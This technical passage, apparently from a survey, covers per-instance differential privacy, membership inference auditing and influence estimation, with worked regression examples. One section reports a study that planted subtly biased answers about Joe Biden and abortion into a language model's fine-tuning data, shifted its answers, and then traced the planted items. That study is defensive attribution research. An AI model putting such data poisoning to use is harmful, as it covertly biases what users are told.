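The same argument applied to the full objective gives θ̂₋ − θ̂ = H̄⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂₋), where H̄ is the averaged Hessian of the full objective. This version is convenient for someone who has not yet joined the dataset, because it uses the gradient of their loss under the current model.

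For a quadratic loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the formula needs no retraining. For other losses, the average curvature depends on θ̂₋, so one must either retrain or use the Newton step as an approximation. An approximate μ is not an upper limit, and an analyst who reports one should say so. Wang notes that the formula covers neural networks with smooth activation functions but not the common ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous. The formula also holds between any two points where the gradient is zero, and in a deep network retraining can end far from θ̂ even when the gradient at θ̂ is small.

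### Privacy losses in the five-point regression

In linear regression, removing an example (x, y) changes the model's prediction at x by the example's leverage times its leave-one-out error, the error in predicting y when the model is trained without that example. For (4, 3), the leverage is 0.533 and the leave-one-out error is 2.14. The prediction at x = 4 moves by 0.533 × 2.14 = 1.14, so the slope moves by 0.286.

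Suppose we publish the slope with normal noise of standard deviation 2. The last column gives the best detection rate an attacker can reach at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Target | Leverage | Leave-one-out error | Change in slope | μ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), either copy | 0.033 | 1.03 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 5.2% |
| (2,3) | 0.133 | 1.15 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 5.4% |
| (2,4) | 0.133 | 2.31 | 0.154 | 0.077 | 5.8% |
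| (4,3) | 0.533 | 2.14 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 6.7% |
| Most exposed newcomer, (4,−4) | 0.348 | 8.00 | 0.696 | 0.348 | 9.7% |
| Worst case, any five points | 0.722 | 11.64 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 28% |

The ordinary influence function would give μ = 0.067 for both (4,3) and (2,4). That is less than half the true loss for (4,3), which is nearly twice the true loss for (2,4).

The last two rows assume that every x and y lies between −4 and 4. A newcomer is someone who might be added to these five points, and the one who would lose the most privacy is at (4,−4). The worst case also lets the other four records vary. The loss is largest when all four are at x = 0.736 and y = 4, which gives a slope of 1.91, and adding (4,−4) lowers the slope to −0.19. An ordinary privacy guarantee for five-point datasets must cover this case, so its μ is 1.05, although nobody in the actual data has a loss above 0.143.

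More data makes the difference much larger. With 100 records, 99 with inputs near 0.16 and labels of 4 could push the slope to 9.6. A single record at (4,−4) would bring it down to 2.0, so the worst-case μ is 3.8. But if the 100 records are twenty copies of the original five points, removing one copy of (4,3) gives a μ of only 0.006. The worst case grows because the penalty on the slope stays fixed while the number of records pushing against it increases. Wang describes a similar contrived dataset for ridge regression and argues that it has little bearing on the data "that a statistician just spent two years collecting". In his simulated regressions, the average loss among people in the data was several orders of magnitude below the worst case.

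The relevant row of the table depends on whom the publisher wants to protect. Wang imagines a census office that publishes a township's average income with noise suited to ordinary households. The noise would not hide whether the richest person on Earth lived there, but that person would hardly mind people inferring that they live elsewhere. Newcomers do matter, however, if the publisher promises protection before collecting the data.

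Removing an example can change the probability of any event by at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. For (4,3) this bound is 0.057, which applies, for example, to the probability that the published slope exceeds 1.2. The worst-case μ gives a looser bound of 0.40. Wang also proves that averages of per-instance privacy losses over random datasets and examples bound the expected generalisation gap. This is consistent with the identity in the section on stability, where the gap is an average over examples, so one record with a large privacy loss among thousands contributes little.

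With several features, the shape of the noise matters too. Equal noise in every direction gives poor protection to examples that lie in directions where the data are sparse. If the noise has covariance proportional to H⁻¹, so that it is larger in directions of low curvature, an example's privacy loss is proportional to its leave-one-out error times the square root of its leverage. This noise has the same shape as the estimate's sampling error, which makes the published coefficients easier to use in ordinary statistical tests.

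### Why the losses have to stay secret

An example's privacy loss depends on the rest of the data. If we first remove (4,3) from the five-point dataset, removing (2,4) changes the slope by 0.286 instead of 0.154. The μ of (2,4) rises from 0.077 to 0.143, the same value (4,3) had before we removed it. The other points' privacy losses also rise.

Publishing the μ of (2,4) would therefore reveal whether (4,3) was in the data. Sharing it only with the person behind (2,4) would still reveal this to them. Wang treats the losses as a confidential certificate for the data holder, and does not resolve how to tell people their own losses without revealing information about others.

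The privacy loss of a group can also be smaller than that of each member. Removing (2,4) and (4,3) together leaves the slope at exactly 1, so an attacker learns nothing about whether the training data included both examples or neither, although each alone has a positive loss.

Using the losses to choose the noise is also a mistake. Someone who wanted μ = 0.1 for the most exposed record might lower the standard deviation whenever the data allowed it, and the noise level would then leak information, as it does when it follows the local sensitivity. Another method Wang analyses illustrates how bad this can be. It publishes one random draw from the Bayesian posterior of the regression, and the spread of the draw depends on the curvature of the data. If the spread is 2 with (4,3) in the data, it is 2.93 without it. An attacker can guess "not used" whenever the published slope is more than 3.95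 away from 0.75. This guess is wrong 5% of the time when (4,3) is in the data, and right 18% of the time when it isn't. With a fixed spread of 2, the 18% would fall to 6.7%.

A per-instance analysis can still help in designing a method with an ordinary guarantee. Wang's calculation for posterior sampling shows that the privacy loss becomes large when the smallest curvature is close to zero. His algorithm AdaOPS therefore sets its penalty using a private estimate of that curvature, as the regression method in the previous section does. *Revisiting differentially private linear regression* (Wang, 2018) compared AdaOPS and a related algorithm with earlier methods on 36 datasets, and the two new algorithms did better on nearly all of them.

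### Individual budgets for training in many steps

The privacy analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the noisy sum of gradients is published at every step. The standard accounting also assumes that every example's gradient has the maximum length that clipping allows. Many gradients are much shorter, so it would be more accurate to calculate each example's privacy loss from its actual gradient. But the older theorems for adding up privacy losses require the losses to be fixed in advance, and an example's gradient depends on the current model, which depends on the noise in all the earlier steps.

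Feldman and Zrnic solved this problem in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2020). They use Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of a power of the probability ratio instead of its largest value. For normal noise, this amounts to adding up μ² over the steps.

1. Set one budget for the total μ², the same for everyone.
2. Before each step, compute each example's clipped gradient at the current model. Its charge is the squared length of the gradient divided by the variance of the noise.
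3. Leave out any example whose total charge would exceed the budget.
4. Publish the noisy sum over the remaining examples, update the model and repeat.

Suppose the earlier five-point regression uses all five points in every batch, clips gradients at length 12, adds noise with standard deviation 12 and gives each point a privacy budget of 1. At θ = 0 the gradients have lengths 2, 2, 6, 8 and 12. Ordinary accounting assigns every point a privacy loss of 1 for the first step, so training has to stop there. Individual accounting assigns a loss of 1 only to (4,3), which then drops out. The loss is 4/9 for (2,4) and 1/36 for each copy of (1,2). If the slope then stays near 1, the loss for (2,4) is 1/9 per step, so it can take part in five more steps. The two copies of (1,2) can take part in 140 more.

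The result is an ordinary differential privacy guarantee for every dataset, even though the privacy loss counted for each example depends on the data. Feldman and Zrnic warn that a bound on one individual's loss is not a guarantee by itself, because the bound depends on that person's sensitive data. Here the algorithm enforces the same cap on everyone's loss. It also matters that the loss counted for an example depends only on its own data and the earlier noisy outputs. For example, (4,3) affects whether (2,4) stays in training only through published slopes that already include noise. The method of Kang and colleagues from the previous section lacks this property.

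The saving is largest when most people's data don't affect the answers to most questions. Feldman and Zrnic consider a platform that counts every day how many users took part in some activity. If each user contributes to at most 10 of 10,000 counts, the noise has to cover only 10 counts per user. Ordinary accounting would require about 32 times as much noise. The answers are accurate only if users stay within that limit, because later counts leave out anyone who exceeds it.

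*Big Bird* (2025) describes a standard for advertising measurement in which each browser keeps its own privacy budget and divides its history into periods, such as weeks. When a purchase occurs, the browser deducts privacy loss only for the periods in which it showed a relevant advertisement. *S-BDT* (2023) uses the same kind of privacy filter to train private decision trees. According to *Private-RAG* (2025), Koskela and colleagues extended individual accounting to Gaussian differential privacy in 2022.

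A serious drawback of the filter for training neural networks is that the examples with the longest gradients drop out first, and those are often the ones the model has not learned yet. In the five-point example, (4,3) takes part in a single step, and training then moves the slope toward 1.286, which fits the other four points. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) say in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that models forget the examples that have dropped out, and they consider filtering largely impractical for real applications.

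### Examples with many lookalikes

Calculating an example's privacy loss from the length of its gradient still overestimates the loss if many other examples have the same gradient. DP-SGD includes each example in a batch at random, which can make it harder to tell whether the training data included any one of these similar examples, even before any noise is added.

Suppose each example enters the batch with probability 0.1 and no noise is added. If an example's gradient is unique, the attacker can tell whenever that example is in the batch, so the attacker's advantage for that step is 0.1. Now suppose 100 other examples have the same gradient. The batch contains about ten of them, give or take three, and the attacker sees only the sum of their gradients. Adding one more example with that gradient to the training set barely changes the distribution of the sum, so the advantage falls to 0.013.

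Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, turned this idea into a per-instance analysis of DP-SGD. At each step they compare the updates that different random batches would produce. If many batches give almost the same update, with or without the example, the example's privacy loss at that step is small. To combine the steps, they use the expected loss at each one, which they estimate by repeating the training several times. The usual analysis instead assumes that training reaches the worst possible model at every step. Yu and colleagues had earlier calculated individual losses for DP-SGD, but only by treating the intermediate models as if they were not random.

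On standard image benchmarks, Thudi and colleagues found that many examples have a lower ε than the general guarantee states, some more than ten times lower. This helps explain why strong attacks fail against many training examples. Examples that the model classifies correctly tend to lose less privacy than those it gets wrong, because a good model produces similar updates for large groups of examples. For some update rules, larger random batches improved the per-instance guarantee, although in the usual analysis larger batches weaken the guarantee.

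A low per-instance ε also limits an example's memorisation score, and it means that the trained model is already close in distribution to one trained without that example. But the ε values are estimated from a limited number of training runs. They also hold only for an attacker who cannot change the rest of the data, since an attacker who removed similar examples could expose the one that remains.

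### Scoring exposure from one trained model

Most models are trained without noise, so μ is infinite for any example that changes the parameters. Yet an attacker who sees only predictions may be unable to tell whether an example was used. Auditors usually identify the examples at risk by training hundreds of shadow models, some with each example and some without it, and comparing the losses. LiRA is a leading attack of this kind.

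Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, replace the shadow models with a formula. LiRA exploits the gap between an example's loss when the model has not seen it and its loss when it has. With squared error as the loss, residual e and leverage h, they compare three versions of this gap:

- exact: e²(2h − h²)/(1 − h)²
- Newton step: 2e²h/(1 − h)
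- influence function: 2e²h.

In the five-point regression, the residual is 1 for (4,3) and 2 for (2,4). The exact gaps are 3.59 and 1.33, so (4,3) is much more exposed. The Newton scores, 2.29 and 1.23, are too low but rank the examples correctly. The influence function gives both examples a score of 1.07. An auditor who looked only at the training loss would get the order wrong, because the model fits (4,3) better.

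For neural networks, they apply the scores to the last layer, which is linear, and treat the layers below as fixed. They tested this on eight combinations of data and model. For each combination, they trained 200 shadow models to find the examples that LiRA identifies most reliably, and 16 separate target models to calculate the scores. The table gives the percentage of the most exposed 1% of examples, as measured by LiRA, that appears in the top 5% of each score. Random scores would find 5%.

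| Data and model | Newton score | Influence score | Training loss | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small network | 62.8 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-20 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 23.5 | 12.3 |
| Blood cell images, pretrained features | 90.4 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 28.8 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews, BERT, last layer trained | 8.2 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
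| House prices, neural network | 74.9 | 75.5 | 52.2 | 22.5 |
| House prices, ridge regression | 13.3 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Building energy use, neural network | 33.3 | 39.6 | 12.5 | 14.6 |

Dorseuil and colleagues count the scores as better than the training loss in seven of eight comparisons. This is a little generous, because the differences for ridge regression and the fully trained BERT are smaller than the variation between target models, and the energy result is based on about seven examples. The improvement is convincing for the images and the house-price network. Still, the scores miss more than a third of the most exposed examples on CIFAR-10 and almost two thirds on CIFAR-100.

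Surprisingly, ridge regression, the model closest to the theory, has one of the worst results. This is probably because hardly any examples in a large ridge regression are exposed, so the "true" ranking from 200 shadow models is mostly noise. The Newton correction makes little difference in these experiments, probably because few examples have leverage near that of (4,3).

Calculating the scores is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than training the shadow models, so the scores are useful for deciding which examples to audit more carefully. They track LiRA better than other attacks do. However, they miss whatever the earlier layers have memorised, so a low score does not show that an example is safe. Influence estimates for the whole network were slower and less accurate than the last-layer scores in the two cases where Dorseuil and colleagues tried them.

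Deleting the examples with the highest scores does not solve the problem, because other examples then become exposed. Carlini and colleagues named this the privacy onion effect. It occurred above, where deleting (4,3) gave (2,4) the privacy loss that (4,3) had before.

### Giving outlying records less weight

A milder option is to keep outlying records but limit their influence. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a model of the real ones. The method first uses a tenth of the privacy budget to make noisy counts of how common each feature value is, and gives records with rare values a weight below 1. It uses the rest of the budget to publish noisy weighted averages, and generates the synthetic records from those.

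A record with weight w can change an average over n records by at most w·C/n, where C is the clipping limit. Its μ for that stage is therefore at most w·C/(nσ), and halving the weight halves this bound. If the total ε is 4, every record has a privacy loss of 0.4 from the counts, and an ordinary record has at most another 3.6 from the averages. A record with weight ½ has a total loss of at most 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. Giving unusual people's records less weight doesn't require more noise for anyone else, but the synthetic data then represent those people less accurately, and they may belong to minorities for whom accuracy matters.

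The measured benefit was small. In a simulated dataset of 6,000 records with 120 planted outliers, the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth of the records fell from 0.760 to 0.728 at ε = 4. Assigning the same weights to random records helped less, so it matters which records get which weights. On real data, the method helped modestly with breast cancer records at larger values of ε, but did not consistently help with census or credit records. The guarantee limits what the weighted averages reveal about one record, but the attacker's advantage of 0.728 in the simulation is still very high.

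The privacy accounting also has gaps. Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the strength of the weighting on held-out data without counting this toward the privacy loss, and that a real system would have to fix the strength beforehand or choose it privately. They also treat the list of rarity scores as a private output in their proof. The noisy counts are private, but a record's score also depends on that record's own values. Using the score to set the record's own weight is harmless, for the same reason that individual budgets are. However, the method sets the cut-off for reduced weights at the 90th percentile of all the scores, so one record can slightly affect the weights of others. A cut-off fixed in advance would avoid this.

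Some systems let people choose their own privacy budgets instead. Kaiser and colleagues found that in some of these systems, a person's actual privacy risk can depend on other people's choices, even though everyone's formal guarantee holds. This can happen because a single (ε, δ) pair fixes only one point of the privacy guarantee, and other people's choices can weaken the guarantee at other points. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a limit on this excess risk to each person's guarantee.

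## Measuring influence when training is random

Training a neural network depends on the random seed, so the difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it reflects both the example and the seed. Averaging over many seeds reduces the noise but hides how much the example's effect varies from run to run.

### Two examples with the same average effect

Panda and colleagues describe two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by a full point in one training run out of ten, and otherwise changes nothing. Each removal gains 0.1 points on average. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first example, because removing the second will probably make no difference. But someone who plans to train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, since there is an 88% chance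 that at least one of them gains a full point.

Suppose accuracy also varies with the seed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. An observer sees one model's accuracy and guesses "removed" if that accuracy is above a threshold. A false alarm is a guess of "removed" when the example was in the training data.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, always 0.1 points | Detection rate, 1 point in one run out of ten |
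|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 36.6% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 55.0% |

A gain of a full point is too large to come from the seed alone, so an observer who allows few false alarms detects the occasional large effect more often than the small constant one. The two trade-off curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 7%, and above that rate the observer detects the small constant effect more often. Which example is more influential therefore depends on whether false alarms or missed detections matter more.

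Influence estimates also vary between runs. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on part of the MNIST digits in two orders, identical except that two images of the same class swapped places. One of these images got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. They found such instability in influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. TracIn adds up the similarity between the gradients of a training example and a test example over the course of training.

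Whether this variation counts as error depends on the purpose of the measurement. An engineer who wants to know why a particular model gave an answer needs the effect in the run that produced that model, which Ilyas and Engstrom's scores estimate. But someone deciding which data to delete before retraining needs to know the effect in future runs.

### Privacy auditing

Privacy auditors also have to detect the effect of one example despite the randomness of training.

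1. Fix a dataset and a target example. Train many models with the target and many without it.
2. Compute a number from each model, such as its loss on the target, and guess "used" if the number passes a threshold.
3. Count how often the guess is "used" for models trained with the target (detections) and for models trained without it (false alarms).

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy puts on the detection rate gives

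ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate).

With a 30% detection rate, a 5% false alarm rate and δ near 0, ε must be at least ln 6, or 1.79, before allowing for sampling error. A claim of ε = 1 for this algorithm would then be false. The same rates require μ to be at least Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 1.645 − 0.524 = 1.12.

Sampling error can weaken the bound a lot. If the auditor trained 100 models of each kind, the true detection rate could be as low as 21% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence for each rate. The auditor could then conclude only that ε ≥ 0.63. With 1,000 models of each kind, the bound is about 1.42. Even if the attack made no mistakes on 100 models of each kind, the auditor could not establish an ε above 3.3. The auditor must also choose the threshold on separate models, because picking the one that works best on the same sample makes the attack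 look stronger than it is.

An auditor can use any output of the model. If we replace the loss on the target with the loss at another test point, the same procedure measures how reliably we can detect the example's influence on that prediction despite the variation between seeds. The difficulty is that this requires hundreds or thousands of models for each training example.

### Leave-one-out distinguishability

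Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, avoid the retraining by calculating the distribution of predictions with a formula. They define leave-one-out distinguishability as the distance between the distribution of a model's predictions when training includes an example and the distribution when it doesn't. They recover three familiar quantities by changing the distance and the output:

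- influence, from the difference in average loss at a test point, for an idealised algorithm that always finds the best parameters
- memorisation, from the difference in average accuracy on the example itself
- leakage, from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities.

The divergence limits how well any attacker who sees the predictions can guess whether training used the example. Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, this limit covers one dataset, one example and a chosen set of queries, and it may not hold if the attacker sees the parameters.

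For the calculation, Ye and colleagues replace the network with a Gaussian process, a model whose outputs at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A function K(x, x′), the kernel, gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. If the training inputs are D, the labels are y and the labels contain noise of variance σ², the prediction at a query q is normal with mean and variance

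m(q) = K(q, D) · (K(D, D) + σ²I)⁻¹ · y

v(q) = K(q, q) − K(q, D) · (K(D, D) + σ²I)⁻¹ · K(D, q).

Write m and v for the values without the example, and m′ and v′ for the values with it. The change in the mean measures influence, and the leakage is

½ · [ln(v′/v) − 1 + v/v′ + (m − m′)²/v′].

Suppose the example is unlike anything else in the data, so that its kernel value is 1 with itself and 0 with every other example. Let its label be 0 and the noise variance 0.1. Without the example, the prediction at its input has mean 0 and variance 1. Adding the example leaves the mean at 0 but reduces the variance to 0.09. The influence on the average prediction is zero, yet the leakage is 3.8. An attacker who guesses "used" whenever the prediction lies within 0.49 of zero has a 90% detection rate and a 38% false-alarm rate.

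Ye and colleagues found the same discrepancy with images. In Gaussian processes trained on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, some examples barely changed the average prediction but were easy for an attacker to detect, especially examples made of random pixels. The divergence matched the attacker's success much more closely than the change in the average prediction did. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) ranks training examples by the change in uncertainty alone, using a Gaussian process built from the trained network's gradients. The score depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so it can't distinguish a correctly labelled example from a mislabelled copy.

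### Where an example has the most influence

The formulas also show which predictions an example affects most. Adding an example s changes the average prediction at q by

c(q, s)/(v(s) + σ²) × the error in predicting s without it,

where c(q, s) is the covariance that remains between the predictions at q and s after training on the other data. At q = s, the fraction is the example's leverage. At other queries it can be larger, because the existing data hold nearby predictions in place and the new example can move predictions on its far side more freely.

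For example, take the kernel e^{−(x−x′)²/2}, a noise variance of 0.1, one existing example at x = 0 and a new one at x = 1. Adding the new example moves the prediction at x = 1 by 0.87 times the error, and the prediction at x = 1.3 by 0.94 times the error. But the leakage is greater at the example itself. If the error is 1, the leakage is 6.7 at x = 1 and 4.1 at x = 1.3, where the prediction remains more uncertain after the addition.

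Ye and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of kernels, the gradient of the leakage is zero when the query equals the example. A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a maximum, but in their experiments on 70 randomly chosen images, the leakage was largest when the query equaled the example. Attacks on trained networks also worked best with queries close to the example. An auditor who wants to detect whether an example was in the training data should therefore usually query that example, while someone looking for the predictions the example changes most has to search more widely.

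They also ran the search in reverse, starting from a random query and adjusting it to increase the leakage. The result often looked strikingly like the missing training image. This attack requires knowing how the predictions are distributed with and without the image. Real attackers rarely know this, but the attack shows how much those predictions can reveal.

### Checking the formula against trained networks

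The Gaussian process in these calculations describes an infinitely wide network with random starting parameters. Ye and colleagues condition it on the training data with the formulas above, whereas engineers train finite-width networks by gradient descent. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the conditioned process and a trained network can perform differently, so the calculation needs an empirical check.

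Researchers trained many fully connected networks with and without each of several dozen randomly chosen examples. The actual change in the average prediction correlated more strongly with the change calculated using a Gaussian process than with estimates from influence functions or TracIn. Examples that were easy to detect in the Gaussian process also tended to be easy to detect in the networks. Retraining took 100 hours on a graphics processor, while the calculation took 40 minutes.

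Ye and colleagues rescaled all the estimates to lie between 0 and 1 before comparing them, so the test doesn't show whether the formula predicts the right size of change. The networks were also simpler than most used in practice. The matrix K(D, D) has a row and a column for every training example, so the exact calculation becomes impractical for datasets with millions of examples.

Within those limits, a formula makes it easy to study how a network's design affects leakage. Ye and colleagues compared two activation functions, which hidden units apply to their inputs. Both theory and experiments indicate that the smooth function GeLU leaks more about individual examples than ReLU, which has a sharp corner. The difference increased with network depth.

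### Distributional attribution

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) use the actual network to estimate how removing an example would change the distribution of trained models. They train several models on the full data with different seeds. For each model, they differentiate through its training run to estimate how removing the example would move the parameters, then move them by that amount. The adjusted models are approximate samples of what retraining without the example would produce.

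One can then compare the original and adjusted models in whatever way suits the decision. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the change in the average output, the change in its variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example of two removals that both gain 0.1 points on average, if accuracy doesn't otherwise vary, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 for the constant effect and 0.32 for the occasional one. It is larger for the occasional effect because their version squares the distances before averaging, which gives large moves more weight.

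They found a similar case in a regression with one input variable. Removing the point x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ changed the average only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run. The Wasserstein distance ranked x₃₁ first, whereas ranking by the change in the average would have put x₃₀ first. On MNIST, they used the method to find training images whose removal would make a prediction more repeatable without changing its average much, and retraining confirmed that the variance fell.

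Researchers usually test influence estimates against retraining with the linear datamodeling score, which ranks changes in an average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose also ranking the changes by other distances, because a method that predicts averages well could still miss examples like x₃₁.

### Influence functions without convexity

The original derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues obtain the same formula from the training process instead. When the steps are very small, training approximately follows two equations:

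dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

dr/dt = −H(θ)·r + ∇ℓ(θ).

Here L is the average loss, H is its Hessian, ℓ is the loss on the example, and r is the rate at which the parameters change as we reduce the example's weight. We get the equation for r by differentiating the equation for θ with respect to that weight.

Suppose θ settles at a local minimum, so that H and ∇ℓ stop changing. In a direction with positive curvature λ, the term −λr pulls r towards the value that makes the right-hand side zero, which is the example's gradient in this direction divided by λ. This is the influence function, and it doesn't depend on what happened earlier in training. In a flat direction, λ is zero, so r keeps whatever it accumulated on the way. The limit is therefore the influence function at the minimum that training reached, plus a possible remainder in the flat directions.

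In the five-point regression with a step size of 0.01, differentiating through the first two steps gives an estimated effect of −0.156 for removing (4,3). The estimate becomes positive at the eighth step, and after 30 steps it has converged to 0.133, the influence function's estimate for the fully trained model.

The proof assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough. The curvature may be zero in some directions, but in the others it must not come arbitrarily close to zero. The example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions, because r would otherwise grow without limit. If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some direction, r is expected to diverge as well. These conditions are much weaker than requiring the loss to have a single minimum.

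Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the result on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the changes predicted by influence functions correlated at about 0.9 with those predicted by differentiating through training. The correlation was higher for smaller step sizes, as the theory suggests, and the remainder in the flat directions hardly affected the predictions.

They also derive the formula without following training. They assume that parameters θ occur with probability proportional to e^{−βL(θ)}, which puts nearly all the probability at the lowest minima when β is large. If the example's loss is the same at all of those minima, then for a small enough change in the example's weight, no other smooth shift of the parameters matches the new distribution better than the one the influence function gives. Ordinary gradient training only resembles a process with this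 distribution, so the derivation that follows training is probably more relevant.

Both results justify the derivative, but it still predicts the effect of full removal inaccurately for examples with high leverage. In the extreme case, a network trained with squared error fits an example perfectly, so the example's gradient and estimated influence are both zero, even though removing it could change the network substantially. The derivative also describes only small shifts around the minimum that each run reached, so it will not reveal whether deleting an example would send, say, one run in ten to a different minimum.

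### Noisy removals

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also suggest why Basu, Pope and Feizi found a poor match between influence functions and the effects of removing single examples. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very little, so comparing a few retrained models mostly measures the effect of the random seed.

Suppose that removing an example changes the average test loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. We would need to train about 800 models with the example and 800 without it for the difference in averages to reach two standard errors. Even if an influence function predicted the change in the average perfectly, its predictions could have almost no correlation with the results of individual retraining runs.

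A poor correlation with a handful of retrained models neither refutes nor supports an influence estimate. Noise is probably only part of the reason for the mismatch. Bae and colleagues showed that damping and unfinished training also make the usual influence estimate approximate something other than the effect of retraining.

### Influence as a trade-off curve

Panda and colleagues take their definition of influence directly from privacy research. They imagine an observer who sees a statistic of the trained model, such as its loss at a test point, and must guess whether training included a certain example. They define the example's f-influence as the trade-off curve for this guess. Like the per-instance privacy loss, f-influence describes a given example in a given dataset rather than the worst case. If the curve has the Gaussian shape, the single number μ describes it, and they give μ a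 sign to show the direction of the effect.

The composition theorem for trade-off curves bounds the influence over a whole training run, without retraining, by combining the curves for the individual steps. If those curves are Gaussian, the combined μ is at most the square root of the sum of the squared μs. With a μ of 0.05 at each of 400 steps, the total is at most 0.05 × √400 = 1.

The other result is the normal limit already used for DP-SGD. If no step contributes much of the total evidence, the combined curve is approximately Gaussian. Gaussian curves never cross, so all the examples can be ranked by μ. Panda and colleagues conclude that this resolves the ambiguity between constant and occasional effects.

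That conclusion goes too far, because the combined curve applies to an observer who sees the statistic at every step. Someone who sees only the final model has less information, so the composition theorem gives only an upper limit on the influence over the whole run, and the curve for the final model need not be Gaussian. In the table above, the smallest Gaussian limit that holds for the example that matters in one run out of ten is μ = 5, although removing it has no effect in 90% of runs. An example whose removal always shifted accuracy by a full point would have the same limit.

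### The f-INE algorithm

Panda and colleagues call their estimation algorithm f-INE. It collects its measurements during training instead of training separate models with and without the target.

1. Train a model on the full dataset. After each epoch (one pass through the data), draw a random batch of other examples and add the target to it. Take the dot product of each example's gradient with the test example's gradient, and average these over the batch. Multiplied by the step size, this average approximates how much a training step on the batch would reduce the test loss.
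2. Repeat the measurement with another random batch that leaves out the target.
3. Train an auxiliary model on the same data from different starting parameters, and subtract its measurements from both sets. This is meant to make the measurements from successive epochs more nearly independent.
4. Treat the two sets of measurements as samples "with" and "without" the target. For each possible threshold, calculate the false-alarm rate α and the miss rate β, and convert them to μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β). The score is the value of μ with the largest size.

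An auditor would use the same conversion to turn 30% detections at 5% false alarms into μ = 1.12. Panda and colleagues describe the method as needing a single training run, but the algorithm as written also trains the auxiliary model. Even so, the compute it needs grows with data and model size in the same way as TracIn's, and is far less than retraining for each example would need.

### Mislabelled digits and planted instructions

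In their first experiment, Panda and colleagues gave a fifth of the MNIST images wrong labels and trained a network with 500 hidden units. A mislabelled image tends to have a strong effect on the model's loss for that same image, so ranking images by self-influence should put the mislabelled ones near the top. On average, f-INE found 13.85% more of them than TRAK and 3.83% more than influence functions, but only 0.05% more than TracIn, a simpler method that doesn't use a hypothesis test. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, f-INE was about as good as TracIn and better than the other two.

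The results for a language model are more encouraging. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on LIMA, a set of instructions with example answers. They first added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and another 50 about abortion. On ten two-choice test questions per topic, the model trained on this data gave more negative answers than one trained on clean data, with increases of 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

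They then ranked all the training instructions by their influence on the test questions, using f-INE and, for comparison, LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models that averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. For the Biden questions, f-INE placed over 60% of the 50 planted instructions in the top 20% of the ranking, averaged over three training runs. LESS placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place about 20%. f-INE also did better than LESS on the abortion questions.

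The scores also varied less between runs. For each instruction, Panda and colleagues divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, so a few such instructions can dominate the average.

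A more direct check is whether a method selects the same examples in different runs. Panda and colleagues measured this overlap on MNIST and found that f-INE was much more consistent than influence functions, TRAK or TracIn. Consistency is useful for choosing what to delete, but it doesn't establish that the choice is right, since a method can produce the same error in every run.

### How f-INE differs from a removal test

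An auditor compares models trained with the target to models trained without it. An audit can make this comparison in a single run by tossing a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it. In f-INE, every model has trained on the target and only the batch used for the measurement changes, so the algorithm does not measure how training would have gone without the target. Its score is therefore not a lower bound on ε, and a low score does not show that deleting the example would be harmless.

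The five-point regression shows how far gradient measurements can be from a removal effect. At each step, the gradient of (4,3) moves the slope by −0.01 × (16θ − 12). Over the first 30 steps, these movements add up to −0.67, but the derivative through training is only −0.133 because it accounts for later steps undoing earlier movements. After the slope has settled at 1, the sum keeps changing by −0.04 per step, while the derivative stays the same. f-INE compares distributions of gradient similarities instead of adding them up, but its √k limit also keeps growing with the number of steps after the model has stopped changing.

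f-INE computes μ for a single step, so its score also shouldn't be read as a measure of how easily an example's removal could be detected from the final model. Multiplying by √k doesn't change the ranking, because the factor is the same for every example. But this only converts one upper limit into another, and an example with a higher limit doesn't necessarily have a larger effect.

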